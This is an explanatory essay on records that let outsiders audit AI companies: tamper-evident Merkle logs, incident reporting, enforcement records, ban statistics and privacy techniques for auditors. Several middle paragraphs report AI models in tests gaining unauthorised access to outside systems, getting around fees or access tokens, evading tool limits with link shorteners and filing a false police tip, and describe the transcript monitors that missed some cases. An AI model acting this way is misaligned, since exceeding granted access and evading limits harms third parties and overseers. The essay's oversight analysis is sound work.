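A browser trusts a website partly because a certificate authority, an organisation that checks who controls a web address, has issued the site a digital certificate. In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued false certificates. Someone used one of them to spy on Gmail users in Iran. Engineers at Google responded by designing public logs in which anyone could look for false certificates. The logs work as follows:

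1. The log operator runs each entry through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short, fixed-length number. Changing a single comma produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. Call the hashes of eight entries h1 to h8.

2. The operator joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, so h12 = H(h1, h2), and likewise for h34, h56 and h78. It then calculates h1234 = H(h12, h34) and h5678 = H(h56, h78). Hashing these two gives a single number, the root, which depends on every entry in the log. This structure is called a Merkle tree.

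3. The operator signs the root and publishes it with the date and the number of entries. Other people keep copies.

4. If someone asks whether entry 3 is in the log, the operator gives them h4, h12 and h5678. They calculate h3 from the entry themselves, combine it with h4 to get h34, then with h12 to get h1234, and finally with h5678. If the result matches the published root, the entry is in the log. This is an inclusion proof. For a log with a billion entries, it needs only about 30 hashes.

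5. To show that the log has only grown, the operator provides a consistency proof. Suppose that the log had six entries yesterday, with the root H(h1234, h56), and has eight today. The operator supplies h1234, h56 and h78. An outsider first uses h1234 and h56 to recalculate yesterday's root, then adds h78 to recalculate today's. If both match, nobody has changed or removed the first six entries.

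6. Independent monitors download new entries and look for anything suspicious. In 2015 Google discovered in this way that Thawte, an authority owned by Symantec, had issued a certificate for google.com that Google had never requested.

The operator could still cheat by showing one root to a regulator and another to everyone else, so the people who hold copies of the root have to compare them.

An AI company could keep its action log in the same form and send the root to a regulator every hour. The root reveals nothing about users' emails or purchases, so the entries could stay private. If the company altered an entry from July after a complaint in October, the log would no longer match the root the regulator received in July.

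None of this helps if the company never logged the action. An agent with a faulty logging tool could delete a customer's files without leaving a record, and the log would still be consistent.

Certificate Transparency relies on browsers to enforce logging. Since 2018, Google's Chrome has required new certificates to come with signed promises from log operators to record them, and it shows a warning when those promises are missing. Certificate authorities therefore log their certificates, because customers would have little use for ones that Chrome rejects. Websites could likewise refuse an agent's request unless it came with a receipt from a log. But this wouldn't stop agents that pass as human visitors, and a small website might not want to turn away customers.

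Outsiders can partly check whether a company's log is complete by comparing it with websites' own logs. Suppose a group of websites received 500 signed requests from a company's agents in a week, and an auditor asked the company for an inclusion proof for each. If the company could produce only 470, its log would be missing 6% of the requests. Researchers used the same method to test TikTok's and Meta's research tools; here, the websites' records serve as the independent baseline. The method covers only actions that reach a website that still has its records and is willing to help. If an agent deletes files on its user's laptop, there may be no second record to compare with the company's log.

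### Who could have caught the false tip sooner?

Anthropic ran the test, so it could have found the false tip first, but it had an enormous number of other records to search. That summer, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, automated monitors checked transcripts of recent internal evaluations of pre-release models for escapes from test environments and errors in how staff had set them up. Haiku 4.5 was not a pre-release model, and it could fill in a public form without escaping its test environment.

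In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic reports that it scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case, from January. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for an outside check by METR.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The company found no other cases as severe as the first four. But a scan for break-ins may well miss a false statement on a public form, and reviewers can only search a log for the kinds of harm they have thought of.

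The police could have caught the tip on the night it arrived if it had carried a label identifying it as an AI agent's work. They could have set the form to reject labeled submissions or send an alert. Without a label, the website's filter caught it as ordinary spam, and nobody had any reason to look at it again. When Anthropic told the police about the tip, 81 days after it was submitted, they found it in the site's own tip records. The police called the delay unacceptable.

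An incident-reporting rule would have helped less, because the tip injured nobody and fell far below the thresholds in the AI Act and SB 53. A regulator could write a broader trigger, such as any false submission by an agent to the police or an emergency service. But the reporting deadlines in these laws, like NHTSA's, run from when the company learns of the incident, and a company that doesn't look may never learn of it. A reporting rule therefore also needs to require companies to search for incidents, or give the people affected a way to complain directly.

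A tamper-evident log would not have revealed the tip any sooner either, but it could have let the police confirm afterwards that the record Anthropic showed them was the original.

The public learned about the case from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. It covers four kinds of behaviour: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, getting around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and using link shorteners to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Bot Mutiny reports that in one case Claude Mythos 5 got a token through a state agency's public dashboard, then ran database queries that the agency normally charges for. Anthropic says that the cases had minimal real-world impact, and that most happened because the model worked around an obstacle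 when it should have stopped. It thinks the false tip was probably example text for the test, not an attempt to mislead anyone.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic doesn't name the organisations involved. It says the organisations asked not to be named, and that naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems. Withholding the names is reasonable until the organisations fix those weaknesses. After that, Anthropic could publish the names and dates with their consent, and outsiders could compare its account with the organisations' own logs. The Philadelphia case is easier to check only because the police spoke publicly about it.

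Whether a rule for "deployed" AI would have covered the tip depends on how it defined "deployed". Anthropic introduced Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 (*System Card*, 2025), nine months before the test, so a rule about every use of a released model would have applied. But Anthropic was running the model for its own purposes, so a rule about products and services for customers would not have covered the tip, and a register of deployments would probably have left it out.

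The duty to log would be better defined by where an agent can act. A developer should log what its agent does whenever the agent can send a form, message or command to a system outside the company, whether the agent is working for a customer or taking part in a test. After these cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour. That removes the immediate danger from its tests, but customers' agents still fill in forms on live websites, whose owners mostly can't tell who sent them.

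## What would show whether AI companies enforce their rules against misuse?

An action log records what an AI agent did, but not how the company responded to a user who told the agent to commit fraud. AI companies forbid such uses and ban people for them. To judge how well a company enforces these rules, an outsider would need to know how many of the users it banned had broken them and how many violators it missed.

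The closest precedent is the DSA Transparency Database, where online platforms must file a statement of reasons whenever they restrict a user's content or account.

### Twenty-one million statements a day

Article 24(5) of the DSA requires platforms to file these statements "without undue delay" and to leave out personal data. A platform registers with its national Digital Services Coordinator and then sends the statements automatically. The form has 35 fields, according to *Record Sufficiency* (2026). The main ones cover:

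- the restriction, which may affect a post's visibility, a payment, a service or the whole account;
- the type of content and the date the user posted it;
- the law or the platform's own rule that the user broke, with an explanation;
- the facts behind the decision;
- whether the case began with someone's complaint or the platform's own checks;
- whether software found the content, and whether it also made the decision.

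Over 180 days in 2026, 367 platforms filed 3.8 billion statements explaining their content moderation decisions, or about 21 million a day, according to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. Software alone made 43% of the decisions. The most common reason given was "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions".

Anyone can search the statements by keyword, platform or type of restriction, but only for 180 days. Under the European Commission's *Data Retention Policy* (2024), they then leave the search index and remain only in daily download files. The downloads and a public dashboard cover five years. A journalist can therefore look up a decision from last month in minutes, but needs someone who can process very large files to find one from last year. The smaller "light" version of these files leaves out the longest text fields, where platforms explain their decisions.

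### What the statements leave out

*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) examined 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023. Platforms based 99.8% of the decisions on their own terms of service and 0.2% on the law. Google Shopping filed more than half of the statements, and its most common reason was promotional text over a product picture. Each of these decisions counts the same in the total as a decision about a terrorist video.

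The explanations were mostly boilerplate. Google Shopping used one standard text for the facts of the case in 99.5% of its statements. Every time Facebook enforced its terms, it cited a violation of "sections 3.2". The optional field for a link to the relevant rule was empty 99.9% of the time. Only eight of the form's 33 fields were always compulsory at the time, and none covered how to appeal, although the DSA requires platforms to provide that information.

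Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, studied 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms filed in its first 100 days. Some of them are hard to believe. X classed 99.8% of the content it restricted as "synthetic media", a category meant for material such as AI-generated images. It also reported acting on every item the day the user posted it, without automation. Facebook stated in its transparency report that software had removed 46.7 million items over about five months, 94% of the total, but none of its statements in the database recorded a fully automated decision.

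In July 2025 the Commission introduced standard templates for platforms' transparency reports, which made the reports easier to compare with the database. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the two for the second half of 2025. The table shows how many times each platform enforced its own terms without waiting for a complaint, with one column for the report and one for the database, and the two columns should match.

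| Platform | Statements in the database | Actions in the platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube (without ads) | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
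| X | None | 20.87 million |

These platforms may not have been hiding anything, since they published the larger numbers themselves. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams handle the database filings and the reports. X scored 1 out of 5 for the quality of its database filings and 4.67 for its report. But anyone who relied on the database alone would have concluded that YouTube hardly moderates its users' videos. Some platforms also filed late, and half of X's statements reached the database more than a month after the decision.

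Some of the vagueness comes from the form. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) used language models to match platforms' terms and conditions to the database's categories, and found that the terms and categories partly cover different subjects. The categories also overlap, so a platform often has to choose among several plausible ones. This evidence is weak, because the model's matches agreed only modestly with the judgments of the one person who checked them, and the study didn't look at actual decisions. Still, it suggests that some platforms choose "other" because nothing else fits.

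Platforms can also misread a label. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* notes that Snapchat recorded complaints from "Trusted Flaggers" before the role officially existed under the DSA. National Digital Services Coordinators give this status to organisations with expertise in illegal content, and platforms must prioritise those organisations' complaints. Snapchat had apparently confused the role with its own programme of the same name. AI companies could similarly misread "cyber misuse" or "ban" unless someone defines the terms for all of them.

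### Twitter's archive of influence operations

The DSA's database contains no posts, so nobody can use it to judge whether a decision was right. Twitter once published the posts too. In October 2018 it released about 10 million tweets from accounts behind state-backed influence operations, including 3,841 accounts linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency and 770 linked to Iran (BuzzFeed News, *Twitter Just Published Millions Of Tweets Linked To Election Meddling*). By the end of 2021 the archive held more than 200 million tweets from 17 countries and nine terabytes of images and video.

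Researchers could study how the operations worked without asking Twitter for anything more. ASPI, an Australian research institute, built a website for exploring the releases, including seven datasets on Russia. Others used the archive to develop ways of detecting new campaigns, but they also needed ordinary tweets for comparison, which the archive lacked. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (2024) therefore matched 26 campaigns with more than 13 million posts by 303,000 other accounts that had discussed similar topics at the same time.

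The archive contained only the operations that Twitter had found and attributed to a state. A detector trained on it may become good at finding the kinds of operations Twitter could already find. The archive also couldn't show how many operations Twitter had missed, or how many accounts it had wrongly included.

The public releases ended in early 2022, when Twitter launched the Moderation Research Consortium and began giving new datasets only to vetted members. According to X, members get unhashed data, whereas Twitter had replaced some identifying details in the public archive with codes.

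### What AI companies publish now

AI companies publish two main kinds of information about enforcement: case studies of the offenders they catch, usually called threat reports, and totals.

OpenAI's threat reports are the best-known case studies. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), for example, describes a scam network that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia, partly using an automated chatbot. Google and Microsoft also publish case studies, mostly about hackers that their security teams track. These reports help people who defend against the same offenders, but each company chooses which cases to publish, and offenders often use several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) mentions a probably Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for another company's video generator, so OpenAI could see the prompts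 but not necessarily the videos.

Anthropic also publishes the total number of accounts it bans. It banned 11.4 million between January and June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months and 690,000 a year earlier, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

A rise in the number of accounts Anthropic bans could reflect more misuse, more users, more fake accounts or better detection. Anthropic's transparency page doesn't break the bans down by reason. The total covers breaches of the usage policy, the terms of service and the rules on supported countries, so a fraudster and a student who signed up from an unsupported country each count as one ban.

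Users appealed 398,000 of those bans, and Anthropic reversed 42,000, which is 10.6% of the appealed bans and 0.4% of all the bans. Neither figure is the share of bans that were wrong, because someone who runs a thousand throwaway accounts won't bother to appeal, and some innocent users won't either. In the previous six months, Anthropic reversed about 3.3% of appealed bans, according to No AI Lockout, a campaign for users who have lost their accounts. The rate may have risen because Anthropic made more mistakes or because it corrected more of them.

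The figures on child abuse material are more informative. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such reports, and sorts them by how it found the material. Of these, 12,614 came from software that matches uploads against known images, and 2,018 came from software that looks for new images. Another 193 concerned other abuse, such as grooming, and the remaining 254 have no category. NCMEC receives every report, so it could check Anthropic's total.

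For the Claude features that fall under the DSA, Anthropic has completed the same standard templates that social media platforms use (*EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report*, 2026). A common format for AI companies could therefore build on these templates.

### What outsiders can check in OpenAI's October report

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two influence campaigns whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. In one, Russian operators ran the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank in Latin America, under the name of an invented woman, Mia Clark. They hired local staff who apparently didn't know whom they worked for. In the other, Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets.

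| OpenAI's claim | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| The Social Research Center published research under a false identity | Partly, by reading its work and interviewing its staff |
| A fake recording about water cuts in La Paz spread widely | Yes, since Bolivia's government publicly denied the story |
| Russians controlled the centre | Hardly, because the main evidence is ChatGPT conversations about pay and hiring |
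| Invented journalists placed nearly 100 articles | Not easily, because OpenAI didn't name the outlets |
| The operators connected from Russia and Iran through VPNs, which hide a user's location | No, because OpenAI holds the connection data |

In *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, Johnson (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the campaigns' impact at 5 and 4 on a scale of 1 to 6, far above its usual cases. The fact-checks and official denials support the Russian rating, but outsiders have less evidence for judging the Iranian one. In *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Antoniuk (2026) notes that one of the unnamed outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but that doesn't show how many people read the articles.

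Naming an organisation makes checking much easier. In August 2026 OpenAI exposed another Russian operation, built around the "International Burke Institute". The institute's website listed at least three current or former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. None of them had heard of the institute, according to the Council's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. If OpenAI named the outlets that ran the Iranian articles, their editors could search their email for the pitches.

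Even a fully accurate threat report reveals little about how well a company enforces its rules. The Iranian articles appeared from July 2025 to October 2026. To judge OpenAI's response, an outsider would want to know when the operators first used ChatGPT, when OpenAI first had reason to suspect them, and when it banned them. The outsider would also want to know about the campaigns OpenAI missed, because a company that caught two campaigns out of two could publish the same report as one that caught two out of fifty.

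### Why a ban count reveals so little

In a hypothetical case, a chatbot has 1,000,000 accounts, and the company bans 10,000 of them in six months. Independent reviewers then make two random checks.

First they examine 500 of the 10,000 bans and judge 50 of them, or 10%, to be wrong. So probably about 1,000 of all the bans were wrong and about 9,000 were right.

Then they examine 2,000 of the 990,000 accounts that the company didn't ban, and find 4 that it should have banned. That is 0.2%, or about 1,980 of the 990,000. The total number of offenders is therefore about 9,000 + 1,980 = 10,980, and the company caught 9,000 of them, or about 82%.

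Statisticians call the 90% precision, the share of bans that were right, and the 82% recall, the share of offenders that the company caught. Nobody can calculate either figure from the number of bans alone. Another company with a million accounts could ban the same number of accounts, 10,000, but get half of them wrong and miss 20,000 offenders. Its precision would be 50% and its recall 20%.

The recall figure is much less certain because it depends on only four accounts. The 95% confidence interval is about 87% to 93% for precision, but 64% to 94% for recall. If the reviewers checked 20,000 accounts and found 40 offenders, the interval for recall would narrow to 77% to 86%. They could also get a better estimate from fewer accounts if a larger share of the sample were accounts that the company's software had flagged but its staff had left alone, and they then corrected for the uneven sampling.

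A random check would probably find no cases of very rare misuse, such as planning a biological attack, so auditors would again need test accounts that make dangerous requests.

Companies should not be allowed to publish accuracy (the share of all accounts they treated correctly) instead. In the example, accuracy is 99.7%, but it would have been 98.9% even if the company had banned nobody, because nearly all users are innocent.

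The DSA already requires large platforms to publish the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated moderation. In the figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected, YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy for users' content but a recall of 0.15%, which means its software caught about one violation in 670. YouTube may have calculated recall in an unusual way, since its figure for ads was almost 100%. Facebook reported a recall of 52%. The platforms reported these numbers themselves, but the DSA shows that a law can require error rates from companies that make millions of decisions a day.

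### Fields for an enforcement record

A useful record would have one entry for each warning, temporary block or ban, and would undergo a random check like the one above every six months. The volume is manageable, since Anthropic's 11.4 million bans come to about 63,000 a day and the DSA's database takes in more than 300 times as many statements.

The table sorts the fields into those that anyone could see and those that only vetted researchers and auditors could see.

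| Field | Public | Vetted only |
|---|---|---|
| Case number | Random number that never changes | Links to the account and to earlier cases |
| Timing | Month of the decision | Dates of the first violation, first alert and decision |
| Rule | Category from a shared list, and the company's own rule | The reviewer's reasoning |
| Product | Chatbot, API or agent, and the model | Exact version and safeguards in use |
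| Action | Warning, block or ban | Any report to the police or another company |
| Detection | Software, staff, a user's complaint or an outside tip | Which detector raised the alert, and why |
| Human review | Before the decision, after it or never | What the reviewer saw |
| Size of the operation | A range, such as 10 to 99 accounts | Exact number, and how the company linked them |
| Outside traces | Front organisations, websites and published fakes | Victims and unwitting helpers |
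| Appeal | Outcome | The user's argument and the company's answer |
| Evidence | None | The relevant conversations |

Ban counts are hard to interpret without the size of the operation, because one scam gang may open 5,000 accounts. A company that bans them one at a time reports 5,000 bans, but it may report only one if it blocks the gang's payment card at the start. The vetted dates would show how long the company took to act after its first alert, which is probably the best single measure of whether anyone reads the alerts.

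The shared list of categories should start from the companies' existing rules, so that "other" doesn't become the most common choice again. It should also separate misuse from administrative grounds, such as an unsupported country. The system that receives the entries could reject any entry that doesn't cite a rule, and automatically compare the number of entries with the totals in the company's reports. That comparison would have exposed the gaps at YouTube, Snapchat and LinkedIn as soon as their reports came out.

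The six-monthly check should give precision and recall separately for each major rule, along with the number of active accounts. An overall figure could hide the fact that a company catches nearly all spam but hardly any fraud. Two reviewers should judge each account independently, and the company should publish how often they disagreed. If they often disagree about what counts as fraud, the rule is probably too vague for its precision and recall to mean much.

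### Would a record do more harm than good?

A public entry in an enforcement record that gives a month and a category would tell an offender who has lost an account very little, because the offender already knows that the company noticed. Companies will object that such a record would teach offenders how to avoid getting caught, which is a good reason to keep the details of detectors out of the public version.

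Publishing recall for each rule is riskier. If one company caught 90% of fraud and its competitor only 40%, fraudsters would know which one to use. But customers and regulators would also see the gap, giving the competitor a strong reason to improve. For common misuse such as scams and spam, publication seems worth the risk. For weapons, where one successful misuse could be disastrous, only vetted auditors and the regulator should see the figures.

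A public record could also harm innocent people. In the invented example, a public list of banned users would falsely accuse about 1,000 people, some perhaps of child abuse. The record should therefore omit names, and where only a few people fit a description, it should also omit the country or combine categories. When an appeal succeeds, the entry should show that the company reversed its decision.

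Deciding whether to name an organisation is harder, because naming it can expose its staff. The Social Research Center's staff apparently worked there in good faith, but a future employer might not recognise that. OpenAI was still right to name the centre, since journalists and officials who had relied on its research needed to know. The company should name the organisation but not its employees, and give it a chance to reply if there is real doubt about who controls it.

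The most serious objection is that a record could reward companies for not looking for misuse, because a company that searches hard will find more and may seem to have worse users. Error rates don't solve this if the company measures them itself. It could check only accounts that its software rates as safe, find no missed offenders among them, and report a recall of 100%. X reported a recall of 98.7% for its automated moderation, nearly twice Facebook's figure, but few people would conclude that X catches nearly twice the share of violations that Facebook does.

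Someone outside the company therefore has to draw the sample from all accounts and apply the same instructions to every company. The company could still dispute individual cases, but it could no longer improve its score by making less effort to find misuse. This makes the check more intrusive. In the invented example, a stranger would have to read enough conversations from 1,996 of the 2,000 accounts to be sure that their owners had done nothing to deserve a ban.

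## How can private or dangerous records be opened to auditors safely?

One good reason to withhold records is to protect the innocent users whose conversations an auditor would have to read. A company may also fear revealing trade secrets or helping attackers. Each of these concerns needs its own remedy.

| Reason for withholding | What helps | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Users' privacy | Group totals, removing identifiers, added noise, secure environments | Delay, because a diagnosis is just as private next year |
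| Trade secrets | Confidentiality agreements, rough figures, delay until a product launches | Removing users' names |
| Help to attackers | Vetted auditors, delay until the company fixes the weakness | Group totals, if they describe a method that still works |

One record can raise all three problems. Suppose a user tricks a chatbot into writing malware, and the log contains the user's name, the design of the filter that failed and the wording that got past it. Removing the name protects the user, but anyone who reads the log could still use the wording. The company could publish the date and the type of malware, and show the rest only to vetted auditors who have signed a confidentiality agreement. If it cites privacy to refuse even that, it probably has another reason for withholding the record.

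Companies can let vetted auditors see closely held information. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that METR researchers now have the same kind of access to Anthropic's internal systems as employees. People without that access have to rely on METR's account of what it saw.

### What each technique costs an auditor

The simplest protection is to publish totals only for groups above a minimum size, such as 50 people, but this hides anything rarer from the auditor. Readers can also sometimes work out a withheld figure by subtraction. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. Even if the company withholds the figure for high frustration, it must be the one remaining conversation. To prevent this,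 the company has to hide some of the larger figures too.

Removing names and addresses keeps more detail, but a 47-year-old dentist with a rare disease in a small town is easy to identify without a name. If the company also removes the age, the town and the disease, an auditor can't check whether the chatbot gives older patients worse advice. Automatic removal is also unreliable. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested an older model, Claude Haiku 3, which was told to summarise invented medical chats without identifying details. The person's gender remained in 53% of the summaries and their age in 22%.

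Delaying publication works well for records of security flaws, which lose most of their value to attackers once the company has fixed the flaws. The delay hardly hinders auditors if it applies only to the public version of the records and they can still test the model while it is in use.

Secure environments such as Meta's clean room preserve the detail in records, but a second team can't check the work without its own access. Researchers often combine these environments with other protections. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini histories that a data company paid volunteers to provide. The company shared the histories without direct identifiers, and the researchers kept them in a restricted system.

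In the most protective arrangement, the auditor sends code to the company, which runs it on the data and returns only the results. Because the auditor never sees the conversations, they can't check whether a strange result comes from a mistake in how the code handled them. The auditor also has to trust that the company ran the code on the right data.

### Why noise hides the rarest harms

Differential privacy limits how much a published figure can reveal about any one person. The company adds random noise, so that the figure would be almost as likely to come out the same if that person's record were missing. Formally, a method M satisfies it if

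Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every set of possible results S and every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ by one person's record. The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so including someone's record can make any result at most 10.5% more likely.

If each person has one record, adding or removing a person changes a count of records by at most 1. The usual way to make the count differentially private is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away on both sides, with a scale of 1/ε, where ε is the privacy parameter. When ε is 0.1, the scale is 10 and the standard deviation is √2 × 10, or about 14.

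An error of 14 would not matter if 12,000 people asked the chatbot about their taxes, because it is only about 0.1% of the total. But if 6 people got help with making a poison, the same error is more than twice the true count, and the published number would be zero or below about 27% of the time (half of e^−0.6). A company with no such cases would have the same 27% chance of publishing a figure of 6 or more, so an auditor could hardly tell it from the company with 6.

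Raising ε to 1 cuts the standard deviation to 1.4, but e^1 is about 2.7, so the protection is much weaker. Asking more questions also weakens it because the ε values add up, so ten questions at 0.1 each give a total of 1. These figures assume that each person contributes only one record. If the company counts conversations and one person may have up to 50, the noise has to be 50 times larger, with a standard deviation of about 700 at ε = 0.1.

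Real misuse can be too rare to detect in counts that have noise added to protect privacy. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. Requests that broke the company's election rules appeared in about 0.002% of US conversations, which would be five in a sample of that size. Noise with a standard deviation of 14 would obscure them, and this is unavoidable because the method works by hiding the difference that any one person makes. To investigate rare and severe cases, an auditor needs to read them in a secure environment.

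### What went wrong with Social Science One

Facebook applied differential privacy to one of the largest datasets that social scientists have ever had. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, the academics Gary King and Nathaniel Persily set up Social Science One to choose which researchers would get Facebook's data. Facebook had no say in the choice and no right to approve the findings.

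The founders expected the first release to take two months, but it took twenty. King and Persily, in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, say most of that time went on negotiations over privacy and law. They thought it would be enough to release only totals for each web link, vet the researchers and monitor their analyses. Facebook, which had recently paid a $5 billion fine over privacy, feared that EU law and its settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission required more. The two sides compromised on differential privacy, which the founders called "a technological solution to a political problem". Facebook (2020) said it spent more than $11 million and had over 20 full-time staff on the project.

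The data, released in February 2020, covered 38 million links that people had publicly shared more than about 100 times since January 2017. For each link, researchers could see how many people had viewed, clicked, shared or reacted to it, by age, gender, country and month. US figures were also broken down by political leaning.

Researchers ran their queries on Facebook's servers and saw counts with random noise added, in amounts that depended on the type of action. According to Meta's *URL Shares FAQ*, the noise could make the number of views negative, or make total shares lower than shares by people who hadn't clicked. Evans and King (2022) warned in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases* that ignoring this noise in an analysis could exaggerate a relationship or even reverse its direction. They developed a correction, but it leaves a wider margin of error.

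The noise hardly mattered for broad questions, such as the ratios that *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) calculated, because the totals were so large. A team looking for a small disinformation campaign would have had much more trouble.

The 100-share cut-off distorted the dataset more obviously. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022), in their addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, compared the dataset with a representative panel of internet users. Fake news made up 2.5% of clicks from Facebook in the panel in December 2018, but 10% in the dataset. People who see a fake story are more likely to share it publicly, so more of those links pass the cut-off.

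Fabio Giglietto, the Urbino researcher whose detection system had relied on CrowdTangle, then found a much simpler error in the data Facebook had given researchers. He compared it with the Widely Viewed Content Report, a list of the most popular material on the site that Facebook published in August 2021, and the numbers didn't match, Engadget reported. Facebook had left out every US user whose political leaning it couldn't detect, about half of its US users. The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) noted that many studies had already used the data.

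Facebook blamed a technical error and said the figures for other countries were sound. There is some reason to think the error was an accident, because it made Facebook look worse. The missing users clicked on fake news less often, and when Allen and colleagues repeated their analysis with corrected data, their 10% figure fell to 7%.

Differential privacy could not have revealed the omission, because it limits what can be learned about individuals from a dataset but doesn't ensure that the dataset is complete. It may have made the omission harder to notice, because researchers had been told to expect odd-looking figures. Meta's FAQ also discouraged them from comparing the dataset with other sources, on the grounds that those sources are based on different measures. That is sound advice for estimating totals, but Giglietto found the error by making such a comparison.

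### Machine-written summaries of private chats

AI companies now study their users' conversations by having a model read them. Anthropic built a system for this called Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, and uses it for the Economic Index. It works in four main steps:

1. A small model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out identifying details.
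2. Software groups similar answers and drops groups with too few people or conversations.
3. A larger model writes a title and a short description for each group.
4. Another model checks the descriptions for private information.

When Anthropic's staff use Clio for research, they see only the descriptions and counts. *Clio* (2024) says that identifying details might still get through if several steps fail in the same way.

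Annamalai and colleagues showed that this can happen. They ran their own copy of the system on real public chats mixed with invented medical ones, and played an attacker who could add conversations and already knew a few facts about the target. With one company's models, the attacker could name the target's disease in 65% of cases and was almost never wrong. With Claude models and 100,000 conversations, the rate fell to 2%. Even that rate could expose many people with a secret illness if the system covers millions of people.

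OpenAI also publishes usage research, including *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which came from a collaboration with the MIT Media Lab. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a special ChatGPT plan and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. All three work for OpenAI, at least part-time or as contractors.

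Outsiders can check the arithmetic in such studies, but not how the company drew its sample or whether the model labelled the conversations correctly. For that they need independent data, and a large source now exists for ChatGPT. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* collected a year of conversations, ending in June 2026, from 73,852 volunteers in the United States. A language model sorted 3.4 million of the conversations by subject.

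If one conversation in 10,000 broke a rule and the volunteers were typical users, a collection that size would include about 340 violations. But fraudsters are unlikely to volunteer, so the collection is more useful for checking what ordinary people do than for detecting fraud.

Even then, the results can depend on how a topic is defined. About 10% of the Rutgers conversations were mainly about health, but the figure rose to 22% when the researchers had a model check every conversation for any health content and included emotional support. A company and an outside team could therefore publish honest figures that differ by a factor of two.

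### Letting outsiders choose the questions

In spring 2026, Anthropic let METR and two university labs, at Stanford and Oxford, design their own studies of Claude's users. Each group wrote a set of questions, and Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 conversations and returned the aggregated results. Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

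Under the agreements, Anthropic could review the researchers' work for accuracy and for anything that would compromise users' privacy, reveal confidential information or help people break its rules, but it had no say over the conclusions. The Stanford team found that in over half of the conversations, people gave Claude consequential tasks, meaning ones that affect others or are hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves. Anthropic also published the results it gave each team, so others can reanalyse them.

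The scheme is much weaker as a way of auditing Anthropic. The company chose partners it already knew, drew the samples and used its own model to label them. It left out business customers and everyone who uses Claude through the API. It also altered or removed groups covering about 3% to 4% of conversations in each study, and says it did so only where a description revealed how users had got around its safeguards. Those changes are sensible for a public file, but an auditor of misuse would want to see the affected groups first.

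The labels can't show how common a harm is either, as Anthropic states in its appendix. The instructions for writing descriptions favour naming harmful behaviour, so ordinary legal guidance may become "uncredentialed legal advice". If Claude is asked what went wrong in each conversation, it will find a problem in each one. Two runs on the same data also produce different groups.

The researchers could not read the chats to catch such mistakes. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude conversations. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording had misled the model. A vetted auditor could measure how often the labels were wrong by reading a few hundred of the underlying conversations in a secure environment.

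Before publishing, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify someone from the results. They identified no one, though they linked one group to a popular open-source program. Annamalai and colleagues don't think this failure rules out their attack, because outside researchers or their acquaintances would know a study's design and could plant conversations to suit it. Anthropic replies that planted conversations would have to be picked at random from an enormous amount of traffic, and that it reveals the sampling dates only afterwards.

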